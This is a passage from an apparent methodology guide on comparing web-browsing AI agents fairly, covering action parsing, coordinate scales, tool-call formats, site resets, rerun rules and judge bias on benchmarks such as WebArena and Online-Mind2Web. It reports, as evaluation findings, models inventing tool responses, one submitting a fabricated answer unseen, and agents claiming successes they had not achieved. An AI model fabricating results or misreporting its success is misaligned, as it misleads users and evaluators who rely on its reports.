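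In an extreme case, 10% of all attempts would be invalid, but they would all occur in the same 10% of tasks, where the model never produces a readable command. Then 90% of runs would survive, whether the model gets one attempt or four. The independent calculation would be far too low for one attempt (12.2%) and too high for four (99.8%). An evaluator can check the logs, rather than rely on the formula, to see how often a second, third or fourth attempt succeeded after a failure.

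Even serious errors can have little effect on the final score. *WebFovea* found stray markers in 15 of 305 runs. Of the 13 that could be scored, only one succeeded (7.7%), compared with 41.7% of the clean runs. If those 13 tasks were of average difficulty, about five would have succeeded without the markers, so the markers caused about four failures and lowered the overall score by about 1.4 percentage points. The affected tasks may have been harder than average, in which case the loss was smaller.

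### Element numbers or screen coordinates

The model can specify what to click by an element's identifier or by a position on the screen. *ComponentBench*, published in August 2026, tested seven models on 2,910 short tasks with both methods. The tasks cover 97 kinds of web control, such as date pickers, sliders and sortable tables. In one task, the page shows three similar tables, and the agent has to filter the one called "Invoices" by two criteria and click its "Apply" button. A program checks the final state of the page. People typically needed two steps per task, and the agents could take up to 20.

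The benchmark has four interfaces:

- **Accessibility tree:** The model receives a screenshot and the tree, and it chooses elements by identifier.
- **Set-of-Marks:** The model receives a screenshot with numbered labels and also chooses elements by identifier.
- **Pixel:** The model receives only the plain screenshot and gives coordinates.
- **Browser-Use:** The model works in the separate Browser-Use framework, with screenshots, information from the DOM and a larger set of tools.

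These are the success rates in percent:

| Model | Accessibility tree | Set-of-Marks | Pixel | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6 | 87.1 | 85.4 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1 | 78.5 | 48.9 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 77.0 | 83.8 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1 | 74.7 | 77.1 | 85.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7 | 73.5 | 63.3 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0 | 54.4 | 50.5 | 78.8 |
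| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | not run | not run | 12.6 | not run |

GPT-5 mini scored 83.1% with the accessibility tree and 48.9% with pixel control, while GPT-5.4 scored 81.5% and 83.8%. Switching to pixel control therefore changed the gap between the models by 36.5 points, from a 1.6-point lead for GPT-5 mini to a 34.9-point deficit. The lead could be due to chance, since each score has a margin of error of up to 1.9 points, but the deficit is far too large for that. Someone who tested only the accessibility tree might have chosen GPT-5 mini for an agent that clicks by coordinates, where it failed about half the tasks.

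This contrast changes both what the model sees and how it acts, so it can't show by itself that coordinates caused the reversal. The Set-of-Marks results help narrow down the cause. Moving from the tree to Set-of-Marks changes what the model sees but keeps the identifiers, and both models lost about the same amount (4.6 and 4.5 points). The reversal appears only when moving from Set-of-Marks to pixel control, where GPT-5 mini lost 29.6 points and GPT-5.4 gained 6.8.

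Coordinates are therefore the most likely cause, but that last change also removed the numbered labels, which show the model what it can click. A cleaner test would keep the labels on the screenshot but still require coordinates. The researchers also accessed GPT-5 mini through a university's proxy server and GPT-5.4 directly through OpenAI, though nothing in the results suggests that this difference mattered.

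In one failed run, GPT-5 mini had to drag a role called "Editor" from one list to another. It aimed one row too high and moved "Admin" instead. It later moved "Editor" as well but never put "Admin" back, so the final lists were wrong. The browser carried out every drag correctly and reported no errors.

Such silent errors make it hard to compare error rates between interfaces. An invented identifier usually produces an error message, but a wrong coordinate usually doesn't, because almost any point on the screen belongs to some element. A model could produce fewer invalid actions with coordinates simply because the browser executes more of its mistakes.

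The better interface can also depend on how cluttered the page is. On pages without clutter, GPT-5.4 scored 86.1% with pixel control and 81.6% with the accessibility tree. With a medium amount of clutter, it scored 72.6% with pixel control and 82.3% with the tree. A benchmark of simple pages would therefore favor pixel control for GPT-5.4, even though the tree might work better on a company's crowded internal software.

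All six models that ran in Browser-Use got their best scores there, but each of its steps could hold up to four actions, so those scores need separate treatment. UI-TARS, a small model trained to operate graphical interfaces, ran in its own harness, so the controlled comparison covers six models and three interfaces. The GPT models used OpenAI's general chat interface instead of its computer-use interface, which may have lowered their scores.

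Some rankings changed, but Gemini 3 Flash came first in all four columns. Its lead over GPT-5.4 with pixel control was only 1.6 points.

### Matching the coordinate scale

Models also differ in how they express a position. In *ComponentBench*, the GPT models gave positions in screen pixels, while the Gemini and Qwen models used a scale from 0 to 1,000 on each axis. Claude Opus 4.6, which the team tested only on a separate set of harder tasks, received each screenshot resized from 1280×720 to 1024×768 pixels and gave positions in pixels of the resized image. The harness converted all positions to screen pixels.

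Suppose the size 9 checkbox is 320 pixels from the left edge of a 1280×720 screen and 360 from the top. A correct answer would look different for each group of models, and a harness that skipped the conversion would send some of the clicks to the wrong place:

| Models | Scale | Correct answer | Click without conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5 mini | Screen pixels | (320, 360) | On the checkbox |
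| Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-VL-235B | 0 to 1,000 | (250, 500) | 70 pixels too far left, 140 too low |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Pixels in the 1024×768 image | (256, 384) | 64 pixels too far left, 24 too low |

Either mistake could select the wrong element without an error message, and in the log this would look like poor grounding by the model. Rounding coordinates to whole numbers from 0 to 1,000 is not a concern, because on a screen 1,280 pixels wide it moves a click by at most 0.64 pixels horizontally.

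A harness that converts each model's preferred coordinate scale can still count as shared if the conversion is exact and the evaluator reports it. Requiring screen pixels from every model would look more uniform but would favor the models trained on them. Coordinate scale may have contributed to the reversal between Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash Next described earlier, since the two interfaces in that test differed in it as well as in how they divided actions into tools.

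A calibration test can catch a wrong scale before the full run. The evaluator creates a page with about 20 buttons in known positions and has each model click them. If the misses grow steadily with distance from the top left corner, the conversion is probably wrong, but if they scatter around the targets, the problem is more likely the model's grounding. The test should use the same screen size and image settings as the real run.

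### Text commands and native tool calls

In the setups described so far, the model writes its command as text in a format that the prompt describes. Many providers also offer native tool calls, also called function calling. The developer declares the available functions, and the provider returns the model's choice as a function name with its arguments. The provider does some of the parsing, so the evaluator may never see a malformed reply. Text commands remain common in research, and Lù and Reddy still used BrowserGym's text format with element identifiers in April 2026.

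Neither method is neutral. *Notation Matters* (2026), which tested compact alternatives to JSON, avoided native calls because providers accept them only as JSON. In its pilot runs, models fell back on JSON when the prompt asked for another format inside a labeled text field. If a web agent did the same, a parser expecting click("169") might reject a sensible JSON command.

The clearest comparison of the two methods comes from general tool use. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MCPVerse*, ran ten models on a benchmark of 250 tasks that require real tools, such as map services, databases and file editors. Each model used native calls in one run and text calls in another. These are some of the success rates in percent when the models received only the tools a task required:

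| Model | Native calls | Text calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.06 | 68.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.28 | 35.55 |
| Kimi K2 | 59.41 | 60.57 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 56.64 | 55.05 |
| Qwen3-235B (2507 version) | 44.82 | 49.66 |

Claude lost almost 27 points, falling from second place to ninth, while the other nine models changed by less than five. Lei and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between their text format and the one Claude had learned in training. In over 70% of cases, Claude invented the tools' responses instead of waiting for them, although the prompt forbade this. Claude might do better with other text formats, so the result doesn't show that it is bad at text commands in general.

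The benchmark's main results also mix the two methods. With over 220 tools available, Claude scored 62.4% using native calls, while GPT-5 scored 23.4% using text calls. GPT-5 had to use text because there were more tools than OpenAI's interface allowed. When Claude used text calls with the same tools, it scored 15.1%, lower than GPT-5.

A browser agent with about 15 actions is closer to the test with few tools, so these large drops probably exaggerate the risk for web agents. The invented responses still matter because *WebFovea* found the same behavior in a browser. Its model sometimes wrote the rest of the task in a single reply, including invented website responses, and once submitted an answer at the first step without having seen the data. The researchers changed the parser to keep only the first action in each reply; keeping the last action would have submitted the invented answer.

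The arrangement of native tools also affects success rates. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) rewrote the same set of functions in up to 32 equivalent ways and tested eleven models on 2,748 synthetic tasks. Success rates ranged from 0% to 97%, depending on the model and the version of the tools. Even for the two commercial models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, success rates each varied by 32 percentage points across the 13 versions they received.

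Browser harnesses commonly offer either separate functions for clicking, typing and scrolling or a single "browser" tool that takes the action as an argument. Liu and colleagues tested a similar change by merging each group of functions into one tool. The groups averaged 14 functions, about as many as a typical set of browser actions. Merging them lowered the median success rate of nine open-weight models by 19 points. Splitting functions into smaller ones mostly did little harm, and reordering the arguments or removing the descriptions made little difference for most models.

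Some of the losses were easy to fix. Adding a sentence about how to call the merged tool to the prompt raised the small model Qwen3-4B's success rate from 36% to 64%. Evaluators can try such sentences on tuning tasks before the freeze and keep the ones that help for every model.

A short pilot can also reveal which formats cause trouble. Liu and colleagues found that about 100 tasks per version ranked the versions for each model nearly as well as all 2,748 did. Simple test instructions written from the tool descriptions worked less well, because models often followed a format in isolated calls but not during a longer task. An evaluator choosing between text and native calls should therefore test both on real tuning tasks.

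If one method clearly suits one model and the other method suits another, the evaluator can use one method for all models, the better method for each, or both methods for every model. The same options apply to the choice between HTML and accessibility trees.

### When the output is an answer

Many web tasks end with an answer instead of a click, and the harness has to extract that answer from the model's output. The AssistantBench conflict described earlier arose at this step, between leaving the answer blank and setting the "success" field to false. Kapoor and colleagues found that when a model followed the harness and explained what was missing, the grader counted the explanation as an answer because it ignored the "success" field.

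In terms of the four failures, this is a harness error that looks like a wrong choice. The output's format was valid, and the model had correctly determined that it did not have the answer.

The conflict particularly hurts precision, the share of submitted answers that are correct. Suppose two models each get 10 of 30 questions right and 5 wrong, and abstain on the other 15. The first leaves the answer blank when it abstains, so its precision is 10 out of 15, or 67%. The second explains each abstention, so the grader counts 30 answers and its precision is 33%. The second model scores lower even though it knows as much as the first and has followed the harness's instructions more closely.

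AssistantBench's instructions also prohibited guessing. Kapoor and colleagues report that some models, such as Claude Opus 4.1, followed them so strictly that they withheld answers even when they had found enough information. Whether this should count against a model depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. A company that would rather have no answer than a wrong one might prefer such a model.

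It is best to fix such conflicts before the freeze by making sure only one instruction covers abstention. If the runs are already complete, the evaluator can treat every output with "success" set to false as blank and rescore all the models. This works because the answer ends the run, so changing how the grader reads it cannot affect later steps. However, some models might have answered differently under clearer instructions, and only new runs can show that.

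### Auditing invalid actions

To allow an audit, the evaluator should log the model's raw output before any repairs, the command the parser extracted, the converted arguments and the browser's response for every attempt. With native tool calls, the rawest available record may be what the provider returned. The logs should also identify failures in which the model never replied, because these are not formatting mistakes. For example, in Lù and Reddy's tests, some pages were too long for the small model Qwen3.5-4B, which caused errors on up to 11 tasks.

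The evaluator should then report several rates for each model:

- the share of first attempts that the parser rejected
- the share of steps that were still unreadable after all retries
- the share of tasks that ended for this reason
- the share of valid commands with a missing target
- the share with a target that the browser could not operate

The first rate shows how well the format suits the model, and the third shows how many tasks the model may have failed because of the format. None of these rates includes wrong choices, so someone has to find them by reading a sample of runs. This takes care, since a second reviewer (a language model) changed the explanation for five of the 20 failed runs it checked from *ComponentBench*.

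A high error rate does not prove that errors caused the failures. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of long tasks with many tools, found that tool errors were associated with lower success for most models, especially GPT-5. But hard tasks may cause more errors and more failures. On AssistantBench, Kapoor and colleagues found repeated failed actions in 32.1% of unsuccessful runs and 24.5% of successful ones.

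Next, the evaluator can run the saved outputs through a more tolerant parser. It might add a missing bracket, accept JSON in place of a text command or read "[780]" as 780. It should repair only the form of a command, because turning "the size 9 box" into element 169 would be doing the model's grounding. The replay should also confirm that already valid commands stay the same. *WebFovea* used an offline replay to check that its parser fix was safe. That fix removes stray markers but keeps one particular pair, so a rule that deleted every marker might have broken valid commands.

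A replay can show how many outputs the harness could have read, but not how many tasks the model would have completed. Once the harness accepts a click it had previously rejected, the page changes and the rest of the saved run no longer applies. Kapoor and colleagues note the same limit in their log analysis. To find out whether an error caused a failure, they would have had to restore the agent and its environment to the point where the error occurred, correct it and continue the run, which they couldn't afford. On a live website, restoring the earlier state may be impossible.

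The practical alternative is to rerun the affected tasks from the beginning. Liu and colleagues did something similar with all their tasks. They first rejected calls that broke the required format, then ran the models again and executed such calls whenever the intended function was clear. For Llama 3.1 8B, this recovered almost all the loss caused by one of the rewritten tool sets. The newest open-weight models in the study, from the Qwen3.5 family, gained almost nothing because they rarely made this mistake.

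Suppose a model fails 30 of 300 tasks because the parser rejected four replies in a row, so the loss is at most 10 percentage points. A tolerant parser can read at least one of the rejected replies in 24 of these tasks, so fixing the parser might recover up to 8 points. The evaluator then reruns all 30 tasks with each parser, and the model completes 12 with the tolerant parser and 5 with the original. As in the rerun test for missing page content, the estimated loss is the difference between the two results, so the strict parser probably lowered the model's score by about 7 tasks, or 2.3 points.

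Every model should go through the same procedure, including those with few errors. If the tolerant parser could change the ranking, the evaluator should rerun every task with that parser for all models, as with any bug found after the freeze, and publish both sets of results.

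## Keeping websites and scoring the same across models

Even in the same harness with the same settings, two models can face different tasks if a website changes between their runs. For example, if the shop in the running-shoe task sells its last size 9 pair on Tuesday, a model that runs on Monday can complete the task, but one that runs on Wednesday can't. Scoring can also differ, because a judge may recognize one model's successes more reliably than another's.

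### Resets, task order and collisions on self-hosted sites

Evaluators run WebArena's copied websites on their own machines, so outsiders can't change the sites, but the agents being tested can. Suppose one task is to post in a forum and another is to report the title of the newest post. An agent that completes the first task changes the correct answer to the second. If the sites aren't reset between models, the second model starts with the first model's posts, orders and account changes in place.

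*Surfer 2* (2025), a report on a computer-use agent, describes this problem in WebArena. Changes left by earlier runs can affect later tasks, which also makes it impractical to run many agents at once. For example, one agent can empty a shopping cart while another agent logged in to the same account is checking out.

The safest procedure is to restore the sites from the same saved image before every run and log in again. *WebArena-Pro* isolates each task this way, so agents can run in parallel. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing models in one harness, also creates a separate environment for each task. Resetting only once per model takes less work, but the sites will differ more and more between models as the models complete different tasks, even if the task order is the same.

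Self-hosting doesn't guarantee a stable task set either. *Web$hell* (2026) reports results on 789 of WebArena's 812 tasks because the other 23 needed a Wikipedia file that could no longer be downloaded.

### What changes on live sites

*Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) audits WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. More than 75 tasks contained fixed dates, many of which had passed. Evaluators had moved these dates forward by different amounts, which can change how many steps a task takes, since a hotel stay eight months away takes more clicks in a calendar than one next week. Akkil and colleagues replaced the dates with formulas such as "20 days from today".

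Websites can also vary with the visitor's location. ESPN's home page may show or hide ice hockey depending on the country, and European visitors often have to dismiss a cookie banner first. Every model should therefore browse from the same country, with the same language and time zone.

Ads can differ between two visits a minute apart. A full-screen ad might cover the size filter for one model, or a sponsored shoe might appear above the cheapest shoe. The evaluator can use an ad blocker for all models or for none. Blocking ads removes some of the variation but makes the test less like ordinary browsing.

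Websites also block visitors that look automated, and this can affect models unequally even in the same harness. A model that sends many searches in quick succession may trigger more CAPTCHAs. If the next model uses the same IP address, it may be blocked because of the first model's searches.

Saving the pages is one way to avoid these changes. Zhu and colleagues offer an offline mode with fixed snapshots, and found that results differed substantially between live and saved versions. They caution that the difference doesn't measure the effect of site changes alone, since a snapshot can also present the information differently. Saved pages work best for reading tasks. On a saved copy of a shop, for example, an agent can't explore parts that nobody captured.

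### A schedule for three models

On live sites, all the models should attempt a task within a short period, in an order that changes from task to task. For models A, B and C, this pattern repeats every six tasks:

| Task | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |
| 4 | C | B | A |
| 5 | A | C | B |
| 6 | B | A | C |

Each model goes first twice, second twice and third twice, and directly follows each of the others twice. Every run should start with a fresh browser profile, and pausing between runs makes websites less likely to block the agent. For repeated attempts, the evaluator goes through the whole list again on another day with different orders.

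Suppose 30 of 300 tasks stop working on Wednesday, and models A and B would each have solved 60% of those 30. If A runs on Monday and Tuesday and B runs on Wednesday and Thursday, B loses 18 successes, which lowers its success rate by 6 percentage points. If the two models take turns on each task, both lose about the same number.

### A rule for crashes and reruns

Choosing which tasks to rerun after seeing the results can by itself put one model ahead. Suppose a model fails 150 of 300 tasks, and the evaluator suspects that website trouble caused 30 of the failures. If half of those succeed on a rerun, the model gains 5 percentage points, while a model whose failures get less scrutiny gains nothing.

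Akkil and colleagues allow retries only for failures with clearly external causes, such as CAPTCHAs, rate limits and temporary outages. A person may solve a CAPTCHA on a site the task requires. Reasoning errors, navigation errors and bugs in the agent earn no retry. Since "clearly" leaves room for favoritism, an evaluator comparing models could turn this into a stricter rule:

1. Before the test, list the events that trigger a rerun: the start page fails to load, the site returns a server error or a block page, the model's provider still returns an error after the normal retries, or the browser crashes.
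2. Have a script search the logs of all runs, including successful ones, without using the model's name or score.
3. If the script finds an event in any model's run, rerun that task with every model, up to two times. The new results replace the old ones, even if an old run succeeded.
4. If no attempt is free of such events, drop the task for every model and report the event and the model it affected.
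5. For events not on the list, let someone decide from a log without the model's name or result.

Dropping tasks can hide a real difference between models if one model's behavior causes the blocks or crashes. The evaluator should publish a second score that counts the original interrupted runs as failures. If the two scores rank the models differently, each model's counts of blocks and crashes will help explain why.

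The scoring program can also crash. In *TimeWarp*, this raises an error instead of recording a zero, so the evaluator can fix the program and score the saved run again without rerunning the agent.

### Environmental barriers in HAL's logs

Kapoor and colleagues used GPT-5 to search 1,634 run logs for environmental barriers, such as a crashing browser, a missing file or an unavailable software package. They report at least one barrier in roughly 40% of failed tasks across three benchmarks. Only AssistantBench involves browsing. SciCode tests scientific programming, and CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce published research. The detailed results are:

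| Benchmark | Failed runs with a barrier | Successful runs with a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 56.4% | 2.3% |
| SciCode | 43.8% | 28.0% |
| CORE-Bench | 40.3% | 10.6% |

These figures don't show that the barriers caused the failures. On SciCode, agents also encountered a barrier in over a quarter of the successful runs, so they can often work around one. Task difficulty could explain part of the link between barriers and failure, as it could for invalid actions.

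The large contrast on AssistantBench follows partly from how barriers were defined. The search flagged runs that ended without a final answer, unless repeated navigation errors or the 20-step limit explained the ending. A run with no answer can hardly succeed, so few successful runs could have been flagged. Kapoor and colleagues checked samples of some other flags by hand but did not report doing so for barriers.

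The published rates also combine all the models, so they can't show whether barriers hurt some models more than others. An evaluator could investigate this by rerunning each model's failed tasks and checking whether those with a barrier succeed on the rerun more often than those without.

### How the Online-Mind2Web study worked

Xue and colleagues created Online-Mind2Web because reported scores for several agents on WebVoyager were near 90%, which seemed too high. They checked 650 tasks from the older Mind2Web benchmark and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. The final 300 tasks consist of 167 from Mind2Web, 24 rewritten ones, 34 from a related live benchmark and 75 new ones. They excluded ambiguous tasks and sites with strong bot protection. Human annotators needed at most five steps for the 83 easy tasks, six to ten for the 143 medium ones and at least 11 for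 the 74 hard ones.

The researchers tested six complete agents, each with its own harness. Each run began on a specified website, and the instructions prohibited Google Search. At least two people judged every run from its actions and screenshots, and a third settled disagreements. The team also had WebJudge, its automatic judge, score the same runs with o4-mini as the underlying model:

| Agent | Success according to people | Success according to WebJudge | Agreement on individual runs |
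|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | 83.7% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 47.3% | 82.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 30.0% | 85.3% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 26.0% | 89.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 24.0% | 87.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 27.0% | 86.3% |

WebJudge first lists the task's requirements, then rates each screenshot's relevance from 1 to 5. It reaches a verdict from the requirements, the most relevant screenshots and the list of actions. It doesn't use the agent's final answer, because agents often claimed successes they hadn't achieved. On average, it agreed with human reviewers on 85.7% of runs, and the agent success rates based on its verdicts differed from those based on theirs by 3.8 percentage points.

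### Harder tasks or stricter scoring?

The scores from human graders were far below those reported on WebVoyager, where Operator had 87%, Browser Use 89% and Agent-E 73.2%. Both the tasks and the scoring had changed, so it is unclear from the drop alone how much each contributed.

The best evidence that Online-Mind2Web's tasks were harder is the team's test of a very simple agent on 100 tasks sampled from each benchmark. The agent ran one Google search, opened a result and looked for the answer. It solved 51% of the WebVoyager sample and 22% of the Online-Mind2Web sample. More of WebVoyager's tasks could therefore be solved with this shortcut, but the test doesn't measure how much harder Online-Mind2Web was for a capable agent such as Operator.

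Scoring also inflated some WebVoyager results. The company behind Browser Use used an automatic judge, then had people review only the runs it marked "failure" or "unknown". As Akkil and colleagues point out, this corrects successes the judge missed but still counts failures it marked as successes. The company also removed 55 tasks as impossible. Counting them as failures would lower its score from 89% of 588 tasks to about 81% of 643.

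Xue and colleagues found that WebVoyager's judge, using GPT-4o, agreed with people on only 71.3% of Browser Use's runs on Online-Mind2Web. They attribute this mainly to the judge counting false claims in agents' final answers as evidence of success.

Akkil and colleagues later had people score Operator on their revised version of WebVoyager, where it completed 68.6% of 535 tasks. This result does not show how much of the drop from 87% to 61.3% came from scoring and how much from harder tasks, because the revision also replaced easy tasks with harder ones and required agents to stay on a specified site. OpenAI had also removed an unknown number of tasks before reporting 87%.

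Separating the effect of the scoring from the effect of the tasks takes two comparisons. In the first, the original judge and people would score the same saved WebVoyager runs, which would isolate the effect of the scoring. In the second, people would score the same agent on both benchmarks, under the same rules and at about the same time, which would isolate the effect of the tasks.

### Why one judge can favor some agents

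WebJudge's average error conceals large differences. It scored SeeAct only 0.7 points lower than people did, but Claude Computer Use 3.7 scored 9 points lower. The success rates and agreement rates in the table above are enough to work out how many runs it got wrong in each direction:

| Agent | Real successes that WebJudge missed | Real failures that WebJudge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 23 of 92 (25%) | 21 of 208 (10%) |
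| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 40 of 169 (24%) | 13 of 131 (10%) |
| OpenAI Operator | 29 of 184 (16%) | 20 of 116 (17%) |

WebJudge was almost equally accurate for SeeAct and Claude. Claude's score fell further because it had more successes to miss and fewer failures to accept. If s is an agent's real success rate, m the share of successes the judge misses and w the share of failures it accepts, the agent's measured score is

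s(1 − m) + (1 − s)w

When the judge's error rates, m and w, are the same for two agents, the judged gap between them is the true gap multiplied by 1 − m − w. Here that factor is about two thirds, and Claude's lead over SeeAct shrank from 25.7 points to 17.3. The ranking can reverse only if m and w add up to more than 1.

A judge whose error rates differ between models can change their ranking. WebJudge missed fewer successes and accepted more failures for Operator than for Claude, so Operator's lead grew from 5 points to 11. If Claude had really been 3 points ahead, errors like these could have put it behind.

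The way actions are logged may also affect how a judge scores different models. "Click element 169" gives a judge much less information than "click the checkbox labeled Size 9", which is why OSU NLP Group asks for detailed actions. A shared harness gives every model the same log format, but the models may still act differently. One might tick the size filter while another opens a URL that already includes the filter, which leaves less evidence in the screenshots.

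An agent's written reasoning can also influence a judge. *Same Executions, Different Gaps* (2026) cites an experiment in which changing an agent's stated reasoning, but not its actions or the pages, distorted the verdicts. Leaving the reasoning out of the judge's input avoids this problem.

Human and WebJudge scores have differed more for newer agents. Steel.dev lists scores that Yutori, which makes a browser agent, obtained from both people and WebJudge. Claude 4.0 scored 61.0% with people and 47.7% with WebJudge, while Claude 4.5 scored 55.0% and 59.3%. Claude 4.0 therefore led by 6 points when people scored the agents but trailed by 11.6 when WebJudge did. Yutori's own agent, Navigator, scored 78.7% with people and 64.7% with WebJudge.

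Researchers run the WebJudge procedure with different models, so the name alone doesn't fully identify the judge. *FocusMem* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro, and *StructAgent* (2026) used Qwen3.5-27B. The run specification should therefore include the judge's model, prompts and input.

A newer judge from *WebRetriever* (2026) also checks the requests a page sends to its server, which can confirm that a filter took effect. Its verdicts matched human ones on 97.0% of runs by SeeAct, Agent-E and Browser Use, compared with 87.0% for WebJudge using o4-mini. The new judge used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the better model may account for some of the improvement. The comparison also leaves out Operator and Claude Computer Use 3.7, the agents on which WebJudge had its lowest agreement with people.

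### Rules and model judges on AgentRewardBench

Scoring programs with fixed rules are repeatable, but they can reject correct work. AgentRewardBench makes it possible to measure this, with expert labels for 1,302 runs from five web benchmarks. Xue and colleagues list these success rates for its WebArena runs, in percent:

| Model | Experts | WebArena's rules | GPT-4o judge with accessibility tree | WebJudge with o4-mini |
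|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1 | 30.8 | 64.1 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 25.6 | 50.0 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3 | 29.5 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4 | 18.4 | 27.6 | 14.5 |

The rules scored every model too low, but by very different amounts. Claude led Qwen by 21.8 points according to the experts but by only 1.3 according to the rules. GPT-4o was 9 points ahead of Qwen according to the experts and 3.9 behind according to the rules. The GPT-4o judge scored every model too high and, like the rules, ranked Qwen above GPT-4o. The percentages are consistent with fewer than 80 runs per model, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

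Rules were better at avoiding false successes. Across all five benchmarks, 83.8% of the runs they accepted were real successes, compared with 69.8% for the GPT-4o judge and 82.0% for WebJudge with o4-mini. But WebJudge was so strict that its success rates differed from the experts' by an average of 10.5 points, compared with 3.8 points on Online-Mind2Web. So a judge's good results on one benchmark don't show that it will work well on another.

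### Measuring judge error with a blinded human sample

To check whether a judge favors one model, people have to score every model's runs on a random sample of tasks. The evaluator removes the model names, the judge's verdicts and any written reasoning, then shuffles the runs. Two people score each run using written criteria, and a third settles disagreements. The criteria should cover vague wording such as "highly rated hotel". With detailed guidelines, Akkil and colleagues' annotators agreed on 95.9% of their judgments.

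The sample has to include both runs the judge accepted and runs it rejected. Reviewing only the rejected runs would repeat the mistake behind Browser Use's WebVoyager score.

A simple correction takes the judge's score gap between the models on all tasks, adds the gap in human scores on a sample, and subtracts the judge's gap on that sample. Suppose the judge puts model A ahead by 10 points on all 300 tasks and by 9 points on a random sample of 100. If human scores put A ahead by 3 points on that sample, the corrected lead is 10 + 3 − 9 = 4 points. *Same Executions, Different Gaps* uses a related method, regression adjustment, with 50 paired human labels.

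A check of the judge's accuracy must report errors separately for each model. *StructAgent* compared its judge with human labels on 150 runs and found 7 false successes and 14 missed successes. These pooled counts give a useful overall error rate, but they can't show whether most of the 14 missed successes belonged to one agent.

### Repairs to WebArena's scoring

Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, show how scoring errors can also affect a comparison of settings. They ran GPT-5.5 on 165 WebArena tasks with a memory aid, using limits of 15 and 25 steps. The original rules accepted 49 runs with the lower limit and 43 with the higher one, which suggests that extra steps hurt. After people reviewed the failures, the totals were 58 and 57. The rules had rejected correct answers in an unexpected format, missed some completed changes and penalized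 agents for how they ended a run. (The reviewers did not check accepted runs, so the corrected totals may still include false successes.)

*WebArena Verified*, the main repair, checked all 812 tasks and rewrote unclear instructions. The original rules often accepted any answer containing the required text, so "112" could pass when the correct answer was "12". The new version compares values by type and checks the site's stored data after tasks that change it. It reduced missed successes by about 11% on the one agent tested.

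The repaired benchmark requires answers in a specified format instead of using a language model as a judge, as ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* explains. This makes the scoring repeatable, but a model that finds the right answer will fail if it gets the format wrong. The harness should therefore give every model the same clear description of the format.

For tasks that involve navigation or changes to a site, the program usually also checks the requests the browser sent, according to ServiceNow's *Evaluation*. The score can therefore depend on how an agent acts. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent that creates a forum post through the site's API. The post exists, but the check fails because the browser never sent the expected request. If a harness allows both clicks and code, this check could penalize models that prefer code.

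Scores on the original WebArena and the repaired version, WebArena-Verified, aren't directly comparable. For example, OpenAI reports 67.3% for GPT-5.4 on WebArena-Verified, but any difference from older WebArena scores may reflect changes to the benchmark as well as the model.

### Tracing recent Online-Mind2Web scores

The highest recent scores on Online-Mind2Web come from company announcements. The table below compares two of them with Operator's original result:

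| Result | Harness | Judge | Tasks | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use Cloud, 97% | Company's own, with Python for reading pages | Company's own, built on Claude Agent SDK | All 300 | After the GPT-5.4 launch |
| GPT-5.4, 92.8% | Not published; screenshots only | Not published | No results for individual tasks | March 2026 |
| OpenAI Operator, 61.3% | OpenAI's own | People | All 300 | 2025 |

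In *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, Müller describes how Browser Use reached 97%. Claude Code repeatedly changed the harness, tested it and examined the failures, so the score measures a heavily tuned product. The company kept separate training and validation tasks to limit overfitting, but the post doesn't specify whether any of the 300 benchmark tasks were used for training.

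Müller also argues reasonably for replacing WebJudge, which relies on screenshots and so may reject data that an agent correctly extracted with code. Browser Use aligned its new judge with human judgments, but the post doesn't include an agreement rate. A new judge may be more accurate for this agent but still make the score incomparable with OpenAI's.

The gap between 97% and 92.8% is about 13 tasks. For Yutori's Navigator, switching from WebJudge to human judges changed the score by 14 points, or 42 tasks. The choice of judge could easily account for Browser Use's lead, even without the differences in models, harnesses and dates.

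The dates matter because the websites change and because Xue and colleagues promised to replace outdated tasks with new ones of similar difficulty. Two results on "all 300 tasks" may therefore cover different sets of tasks. Müller attributes the few failures in Browser Use's run to unavailable sites, changed sites and ambiguous instructions, so an agent that scores this high could gain or lose points just by running in a different week.

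Secondary lists add their own errors. Browser Use and Steel.dev list different scores for the agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 and for TinyFish, which has 81% on one list and 90% on the other. Readers should check such scores against the published results for individual tasks.

Browser Use has published its prompts, results and judgments, so other researchers can rescore the results with a different judge or have people score a blinded sample. A fair comparison with GPT-5.4 would require the same records from OpenAI, or new runs of both agents on the same tasks and dates.

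## Calculating the model difference and its uncertainty

HAL's Online-Mind2Web results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 are well suited to a worked example, because HAL ran both models in both of its web harnesses on the same 300 tasks. Each model appears twice in the overall ranking (GPT-5 in places 1 and 12, Claude in 2 and 7), so it is important to check which score belongs to which harness. HAL's separate pages for the two harnesses, *SeeAct* and *Browser-Use*, give these figures:

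| | SeeAct | Browser-Use | SeeAct minus Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium) | 42.33% (127 tasks) | 32.00% (96 tasks) | +10.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.67% (110 tasks) | 40.00% (120 tasks) | −3.33 |
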